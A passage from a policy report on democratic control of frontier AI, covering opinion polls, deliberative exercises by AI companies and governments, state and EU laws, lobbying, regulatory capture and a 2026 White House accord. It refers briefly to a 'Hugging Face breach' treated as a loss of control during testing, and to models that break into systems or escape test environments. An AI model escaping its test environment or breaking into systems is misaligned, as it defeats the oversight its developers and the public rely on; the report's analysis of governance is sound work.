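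These institutions get more support when people can choose more than one. In May 2026, Fox News found that 54% of voters gave responsibility to the industry and 51% to the federal government, so some must have named both. Voters in contested areas "overwhelmingly" supported a new federal AI agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. Campaigners for almost any regulator could therefore cite a poll that supports their choice.

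Gold's poll came closest to addressing democratic control. Voters in both parties thought the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Few people would choose the billionaires with that wording, and the result does not show whether voters want a licensing agency, a citizens' assembly or simply a more active Congress.

### Opinion outside the United States

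Support for AI regulation is common in other countries, though Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a KPMG study that Axios described in 2023, 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. In KPMG's 2025 study with the University of Melbourne, which covered 47 countries, 70% did.

Confidence in government varied much more. In the 2023 study, 86% of people in China and 70% in India were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government. Governments would probably have to exercise democratic control of AI, but in three of the richest democracies fewer than half of people were confident that theirs could regulate it.

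In 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries and found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. American polls are therefore a poor guide to how quickly people elsewhere want AI to develop, even though everyone would share the risk of a catastrophe.

### Experts and company staff

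Pew has also asked the public and experts the same questions. In 2024 it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found through AI conference programmes. It published the results in 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
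| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 58% | 56% |
| Have little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about the technology but almost as doubtful about the companies. Their doubts seemed to depend partly on where they worked, as 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% at private firms. Self-interest could explain the gap, or company researchers could know more about the precautions their employers take.

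Public concern about AI has been fairly stable since 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg point out that the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. But Pew had already measured 52% in 2023, so almost all of the increase happened before the latest systems existed.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported the views of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. Asked in late 2023 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

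The AI Policy Institute had found earlier that year that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, while researchers were almost evenly divided. The two surveys used different questions, and the researchers came from many countries, so the true gap between voters and researchers could be smaller. Researchers may also have changed their minds after the incidents of 2026.

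Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier AI companies, and the employees who signed the letter asking for a slowdown were not a random sample.

Researchers and the public have also differed over whom to trust. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The researchers most trusted international and scientific organisations to manage AI in the public interest, and had little trust in national militaries. Americans surveyed in 2018, by contrast, ranked the US military among the institutions they trusted most. Even if researchers and voters both want outside control of AI, they may want very different people to exercise it.

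European specialists have given their views on public participation more directly. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that is meant to bring out disagreements among experts. Of the 203 people invited in 2024, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Most worked in universities, think tanks or European institutions, and no more than two in either round came from industry.

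In the first round, which only 22 people answered, 55% (12 people) were especially concerned about the concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about discrimination by algorithms. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the European Union should continue to rely on industry self-regulation.

Most of the panel thought new forms of participation, such as citizens' panels, would be desirable but not very likely. Yet when Ojanen and colleagues asked the panel to rank priorities for AI governance, participation came last, behind measures such as safety evaluations and the regulation of computing power. One participant said it was even more important to define the institutions that citizens' views would feed into. The panel was also more divided than the American public about holding back AI development. Among its members, 48% thought it desirable for safety concerns to lead to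 severe restrictions on larger models, and 24% thought it undesirable.

### Whether companies take more risk than the public would

Altman has defended looser guardrails than Anthropic's by saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (quoted by Austin). Most Americans would probably accept fewer bad things than he would. But the polls mainly asked about speed and rules, not how large a chance of catastrophe people would tolerate.

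People can want slower development without being less tolerant of risk. Suppose two people would each accept up to a 2% chance of catastrophe in return for AI's benefits. One thinks the chance is 1% and wants to go ahead, while the other thinks it is 10% and wants to stop. They disagree about the facts, which an expert might be able to settle. The public seems to expect more harm than experts do. In October, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The public may also expect smaller benefits than the researchers in Pew's survey.

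The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace too. If they mean it, competition is making the companies move faster than either their leaders or the public would choose, and executives who shared the public's views might not slow them down.

The polls therefore support the claim that the present arrangement produces faster development, under weaker rules, than most Americans want. They give only indirect support to the claim that it creates more risk than the public would accept if everyone agreed on how large the danger is. The companies are not solely responsible for the gap between public preferences and current practice. President Trump, whom voters elected, opposed a slowdown, and 67% of adults told AP-NORC that they disapproved of how he was handling AI.

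## Experiments in public deliberation about AI

Most people who answer polls about AI have had little reason to study it. Since 2023, companies, universities and governments have asked groups of citizens to discuss AI or write rules for it, often after the participants have learned more about it. Some of these exercises resemble citizens' assemblies, where organisers choose members by lottery to match the population, while others are closer to elaborate surveys.

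### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic has trained its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution. The model produces pairs of answers, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes answers like it more likely. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could supply the principles.

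For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though its records did not allow balancing by race. The researchers excluded anyone who had neither read nor talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Those people therefore had no say, although the technology may affect them as much as anyone else.

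Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant normally had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a new constitution could not give the model the means to do so.

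The researchers wanted to choose those of the 275 statements that people with different outlooks could accept. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a member of the first group would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second group. A statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other scored 0.45, while one with 86% support in both scored 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, setting the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

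*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, since either group could in effect block a statement the other liked. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group had no such protection.

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for training. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also encouraged good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour.

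Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |

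The human ratings use the Elo scale, on which a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the standard model in about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant, and the gap in helpfulness was not significant.

The bias test asks a model questions without giving it enough information to answer them and checks whether it relies on stereotypes, for example by assuming that the older of two people cannot use a phone. Bias fell relatively sharply for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. On political questions, the public model matched the opinions of every group, from very liberal to very conservative, slightly less closely, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

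Because the two models were otherwise the same, the experiment is good evidence that a constitution written by the public can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It does not show that the principles worked better because the public wrote them, since Anthropic's staff could also have written a principle about disability. Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether the model obeyed each principle, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also pointed out.

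The participants voted without hearing from experts, seeing examples of a model's behaviour or talking to one another, so the exercise shows little about what people would conclude after deliberation. Anthropic later used only one of the principles in a released model, and it concerned disability.

### OpenAI's consultations

In May 2023 OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting public views. According to The Decoder, the teams worked on tools such as video discussions and crowdsourced audits of AI models. OpenAI said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. Many teams found that public opinion changed frequently, which is a reason not to treat one exercise's result as a lasting mandate. They also struggled to recruit people with poor access to technology.

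OpenAI later consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices.

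OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate public support for the rules, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The model could have predicted which answer people would like even where the rules did not favor one.

Most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models could write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted it to allow more political content tailored to particular people,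 but it refused. It postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

In refusing, OpenAI was more cautious than the people it consulted, because it feared that someone could use tailored messages to manipulate voters on a huge scale. The participants had judged one answer at a time, without being asked to consider what would happen if a campaign sent millions of such messages. If their rankings had been binding, OpenAI would have had to remove a safeguard. An assembly that had first heard evidence about mass persuasion might have decided to keep it.

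OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. A follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, tested how well people's stated reasons predict their choices. In the original study, participants had written and rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt. The researchers used these criteria to score new answers, then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people to rank them. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in slightly more than 60% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's average ranking, ordering about three-quarters of the pairs correctly. Written principles therefore seem to be a rough guide to what any one person wants from a model.

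### Stanford's forums with Meta and other companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several forums with Meta using a method called Deliberative Polling. Organisers survey a sample of the population, give its members balanced information, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

For the forum of October 2023, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 did so over a weekend. Another 1,108 formed a control group that only answered the surveys. The participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, on questions such as whether a chatbot should discuss offensive topics and whether people should be able to use one for a romantic relationship.

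The participants were probably more interested in AI than the general public, although *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes them as highly representative of the four countries. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while the Pew Research Center found four months later that only 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. People willing to spend a weekend discussing AI tend to be unusually interested in it, and weighting the results by age, gender and education does not correct for this.

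Participants generally became more positive about AI. The share of American participants who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and the share of Spanish participants from 65.8% to 74.6%. The share also rose in all five countries of the 2024 forum, by amounts ranging from one percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey.

In November 2025 Meta and Stanford asked 319 Americans about AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. They started out less favourable to AI than the 2023 participants, but they too became more positive. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) also recorded how their views on rules changed.

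| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses should always process the surroundings and decide for themselves what to record | 18% | 16% | 55% | 73% |
| There should be no rules on using the glasses in public | 36% | 24% | 48% | 65% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 32% | 39% | 49% | 46% |
| Companies should decide how people use them in public | 23% | 24% | 59% | 63% |
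| People should decide for themselves, following social norms | 59% | 68% | 19% | 18% |

The clearest shifts in opinion were against glasses that record on their own and against having no rules. Support for government control also seemed to rise, but mostly because fewer people had no opinion, and the average rating of that proposal hardly changed. Participants doubted the government's motives and competence. They became surer that the glasses needed rules, but did not trust governments or companies much more to write them. They also became more positive about AI, which counts against the view that people want rules only because they dislike the technology or know little about it.

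That month Stanford also ran a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were not among the partners. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants from the United States and India favoured using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them in medicine and finance. They were more willing to accept these riskier uses if a person had to approve the agent's final action.

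It is hard to tell whether the companies did anything differently as a result. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the participants' views but no product that Meta changed because of them. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests they confirmed what the company was already doing.

### Panels run by governments and non-profits

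In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry worked with Stanford on an online assembly about using AI to protect the integrity of information. The ministry sent text messages to about 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected roughly 450 of the people who volunteered. The participants met in groups of about ten to discuss how to deal with false and fraudulent content, including advertisements that used AI to impersonate celebrities.

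That July, Taiwan passed a law requiring large online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and making them liable for some losses from fraud. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister when the assembly met, has said it helped produce the law. The government already had good reasons to act against fraud, so it might have passed something similar anyway. Still, the assembly's discussions led fairly quickly to a law that companies had to obey, and none of the corporate exercises did. Although the assembly could only advise, voters could remove the government it advised.

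European governments and foundations have also held panels. In early 2024 Belgium, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to give their views on the EU's approach to AI. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a German panel on disinformation that year also considered online contributions from thousands of people. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, organisers collected opinions from more than 11,000 people, who volunteered and so were not a random sample. All three exercises were advisory.

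### AI as a mediator

A large assembly produces more opinions than its members can read, and summarising them takes time. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could do the summarising. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tried it with small groups of people in Britain.

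Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a divisive question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. A language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to choose the most widely acceptable ones. Members ranked the chosen statements and criticised the winner, which the system then revised.

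The researchers had other participants act as mediators, with a bonus for writing statements that the group liked. Group members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Independent judges also rated the AI's statements as clearer and fairer, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system's revisions gave weight to minority criticisms rather than only repeating the majority's opinion. A virtual assembly of about 200 people chosen to match the British population produced similar results.

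The advantage of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The members exchanged text instead of talking, heard no expert evidence, and discussed general political questions rather than AI. The experiment shows that AI can help people find a statement they all accept, but it does not show that such a statement will be wise.

A system like this could shorten an assembly, which would help the public reach decisions before a company releases its next model. But an assembly considering whether to restrict AI companies should probably not let one of those companies' models write its conclusions, at least unless outsiders can inspect the model and members can reject its drafts.

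### The Democracy Levels framework

Ovadya and colleagues rank such exercises by how much power the organiser gives up. They modelled their six levels on those engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. For a company deciding whether to release a new model, the levels would work as follows.

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| **0** | The company decides alone. |
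| **1** | The company asks an assembly for advice when it wants to, on a question it chooses, and can ignore the answer. |
| **2** | The assembly's decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. |
| **3** | The assembly's decision binds the company, provided it is lawful and technically possible. |
| **4** | A binding assembly meets automatically whenever a stated condition arises, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability. |
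| **5** | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when to hold assemblies and how they should work. |

Level 1 is democratic input. Democratic control begins at about level 4, because at level 3 the company can still choose which questions to ask.

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, put both Meta's forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI at level 1. Anthropic's experiment could have reached level 2 if the company had announced in advance how it would select and edit the public's principles and on what grounds it might reject them. It could have reached level 3 if Anthropic had also promised to adopt the result.

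The framework also grades the quality of a process, including how representative, informed and deliberative it is, and whether anyone can act on its decisions. Anthropic's participants produced text that went almost directly into training, but they did not deliberate. Meta's participants deliberated for a weekend with help from experts, but they produced ratings of proposals, which the company could interpret as it liked. Quality matters more at higher levels, because a binding decision by badly informed people could be worse than no consultation.

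The levels measure how much power people have over a question, not how important the question is, so letting the public decide how polite a chatbot should be could count as level 3.

### Questions the sponsors did not ask

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting those people. One of their examples is the safety standard a model must meet before release.

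Most of the company exercises concerned decisions that fit these conditions poorly, because users can usually switch to another chatbot. Exceptions included decisions about AI glasses that record bystanders and political messages that could influence an election. But no company asked people in these exercises whether it should train a more powerful model, how fast it should proceed or what would make it stop. *Understanding AI adoption*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the lab's own forums, which cover a similar range of topics, including information integrity and AI in schools.

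Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not address public input into a company's governance. They worried that their method might distract from such input, or that people might wrongly think it suitable for governance decisions.

Two exercises in 2023 came closer to addressing catastrophic risk. The Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI to ask about 1,000 Americans which risks from AI mattered most to them. In Britain, the non-profit Connected by Data recruited 11 people to follow events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit, and they recommended, among other things, an international body to govern AI. Neither group had authority over a developer, and 11 people are too few to represent a country. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would directly address the pace of AI development.

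Learning what an informed sample of the public thinks about the pace of AI development would be useful, because the existing evidence is mixed. Most Americans tell pollsters they want slower development, but participants in the Stanford forums became more positive about AI as they learned about it. Those forums did not examine catastrophic risk, however, and people who spent a weekend hearing about it might well become more cautious.

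### Sponsors' influence and the lack of follow-up

A sponsor can influence an assembly through the way it is designed. Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum, but Stanford had an advisory committee check the briefing materials, and experts with competing views answered participants' questions. For the industry forum, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* shows that the reviewers included the Project itself, which was also one of the convening partners. The materials were not necessarily biased, but a reviewer with no part in organising the forum would have been more independent.

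*From Clicks to Consensus* cites research showing that elites cannot easily manipulate such panels by how they frame an issue. This is reassuring about how people weigh the arguments they hear, but less so about arguments they never hear. In a forum on how to design AI agents, nobody has much reason to argue that a company should stop building them. At the 2025 wearables forum, 56.5% of participants also used a chatbot that could answer questions only from the briefing materials, so its answers could not include anything those materials left out.

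Control groups help rule out news events as the cause of the changes in opinion. But the controls neither read the briefings nor joined the discussions, so comparing them with the participants cannot show which of the two changed people's minds. Organisers could find out by giving a third group the briefings without the discussion, or by giving two groups briefings from opposing sides.

The forums' results also come from surveys taken soon after the discussions, and opinions formed over a weekend may not last. Stanford began a longer study in 2019 by bringing more than 500 American voters together to discuss politics. A year later, their voting still differed from a control group's. A similar study of AI would show whether people keep their new views when the technology changes or when something like the Hugging Face breach happens.

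Companies' responses also need follow-up. OpenAI did better than most by describing some of the changes it accepted and rejected, and explaining why. If every sponsor published such a list and reported a year later which changes it had kept, participants could at least tell whether their work had made a difference.

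## How laws and voluntary agreements have been made

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI since 2024. Most require companies to publish or report information. The main exception is the EU's, which lets a public body take a model off the market. AI companies have also made a voluntary agreement with the White House and planned another among themselves. In autumn 2026, members of Congress and a panel advising California's governor proposed much stronger public powers.

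### What public bodies can do now

The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

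The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission authority over the release of models in Europe, but not over their training. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably could not have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. A developer could also avoid the Commission's authority by not offering a model in Europe, though it would lose many customers.

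California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue.

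SB 53 gives the public less information than its reporting duties might suggest. It exempts from the state's public records law both incident reports and companies' assessments of the risks of using models internally, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The law also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts whether to widen the definition to include such cases, according to his office's announcement, which Random Lengths News reprinted as *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

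That month California also enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish its criteria for the independent organisations by May 2027 and finish key work on the register by December 2027. Newsom also asked in his order whether developers should have to let outsiders verify their safety documents, which implies that neither law already requires it.

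New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill than California's SB 53. The RAISE Act, as legislators approved it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and removed the prohibition. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

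| Law | When it applies | Main public power | Can officials stop training? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Enforceable since August 2026 | Test models, demand changes and fine developers | No | Yes, within the EU |
| **California SB 53** | Since January 2026 | Receive reports and seek penalties | No | No |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | In stages during 2027 | Set standards for assessors and auditors | No | No |
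| **New York RAISE Act** | From January 2027 | Receive reports and seek penalties | No | No |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Enacted by October 2026 | Require disclosure and incident reports | No | No |

The US government can also obstruct a developer without any law on frontier AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the export controls that the government used on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a tool that can amount to a ban. An elected president controls such powers, but Cato thinks they are open to abuse because he can use them for reasons unrelated to safety.

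### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to test them rigorously and barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* recounts that critics feared the bill would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI. Governor Newsom vetoed it, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best approach.

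Newsom then set up a working group to look for alternatives. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group took advice from more than 60 experts and reported in June 2025. SB 53 followed that September. According to its committee analysis, legislators changed the bill to meet opponents' concerns after the committee had approved it 10–0. They dropped a requirement for outside audits, among other things.

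Elected officials made each of these decisions, and voters could have punished them for it, so this was democratic control in the formal sense. But a governor might veto a bill because its critics have persuaded him or because he fears that large companies will leave his state, and observers cannot tell from the veto alone which reason explains it.

### Closed meetings in Congress

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums", at which technology executives and other invited guests briefed senators. The public and the press could not attend. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a non-profit that studies AI policy, had written to Schumer beforehand to object. They asked him to release the briefing materials and to invite people harmed by badly designed AI systems.

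Trade union leaders and civil rights advocates took part in the forums alongside executives, and Schumer's office published many participants' written statements. But outsiders could not hear how executives answered senators' questions, and the Senate released no full record. The resulting report emphasised new funding for AI and, according to Hickok and Rotenberg, contained little about guardrails.

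Hickok and Rotenberg believe that holding senators' meetings with AI companies in secret contributed to the failure of later AI bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. The secrecy may have hurt the bills, but Congress also did not act when Sam Altman told a public Senate hearing, televised live in May 2023, that the government should license the most powerful models. The stronger objection to closed meetings is that voters cannot judge how well their senators questioned the companies if they never heard the questions.

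### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress passed no frontier safety law, and some members tried to stop states from passing such laws. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

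The White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework that urged Congress to override state laws without creating a new regulator. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) called the framework a power grab that would replace the state laws with almost nothing.

In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that offered more in return for overriding state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft would have given the federal testing centre a basis in law and might have cancelled the three states' frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing unless its sponsors fixed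 the part that might cancel those laws.

The democratic argument for a single national law is that California has less than an eighth of the country's people, and those in the other 49 states have no vote on rules that may in practice determine how companies build models for everyone. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the question was whether Congress would build a clear national framework. The democratic argument works only if Congress sets real requirements, because if a federal law mainly cancels state rules, voters everywhere lose the protection that some of them had won.

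### Money and lobbying

AI companies and their allies spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, some of them on opposing sides. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposed most state regulation of AI. Its first named target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

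Those are announced sums, which can differ from what a committee eventually reports to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future's initial commitments would have paid for the federal testing centre for ten years, and Anthropic's gift for two.

This money did not produce a Congress that opposes regulation. Democrats won both chambers, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. But campaign money can influence legislators without changing who wins. A state senator who sees a committee spend millions against the sponsor of one AI bill may decide not to sponsor the next one, and nobody will record that decision. Anthropic's spending raises a similar concern, even for people who like its policies, because the company has money that ordinary voters lack and is using it to influence who will regulate it.

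Companies also lobby legislators directly. According to MacCleery, more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI law, in a state with 100 legislators. Legislators removed the law's duty of care and its ban on algorithmic discrimination. The law dealt with uses of AI such as hiring and lending, so this case is only indirect evidence about frontier development.

### Research on regulatory capture

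Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules or regulators meant to constrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want, because they care about it more than anyone else does. Suppose a safety rule would cost one company $1 billion and make each of 260 million American adults $10 better off. The public would gain $2.6 billion in total, but the company has reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it for a $10 gain.

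Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about whether and how this was happening in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They described several ways in which companies exert influence:

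| Channel of influence | Experts who identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| The industry's status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The study can show where to look for industry influence, but 17 interviews cannot measure how much industry pressure changed any law. Some of the experts interviewed may also have been competing with the companies for policymakers' attention. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, and finding non-industry funding for AI research and policy work.

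Later events fit parts of this account. Executives had a chance to set the agenda at the Insight Forums, and the companies control most of the information about their own incidents. Capture may explain why the New York and California bills were weakened, but legislators may also have honestly concluded that the first versions went too far. The 99–1 vote suggests that AI companies can't always get what they want from Congress, since many of them had wanted relief from state laws.

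### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The National Law Review describes the four layers of checks to which the companies agreed:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems unexpectedly.
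2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator examines the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

Banks and other regulated companies have long used similar layers of oversight, but they must also answer to a regulator. The accord names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties. It does not define "independent auditor" or require anyone to publish an audit. If an auditor found that a model was likely to escape its test environment, and the board committee decided to continue, neither would have to tell the public.

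The accord could still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive the public, and Cato points out that breaking a published promise might give it grounds to do so. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry began weeks before the accord, so the agency was not enforcing the accord.

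Deception law is a weak substitute for a safety standard. It punishes a company for breaking its word, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A promise of "robust" controls is also hard to break, because nobody has defined "robust." And the FTC is not well insulated from the president who negotiated the accord. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court now lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will.

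### A standards body without a regulator

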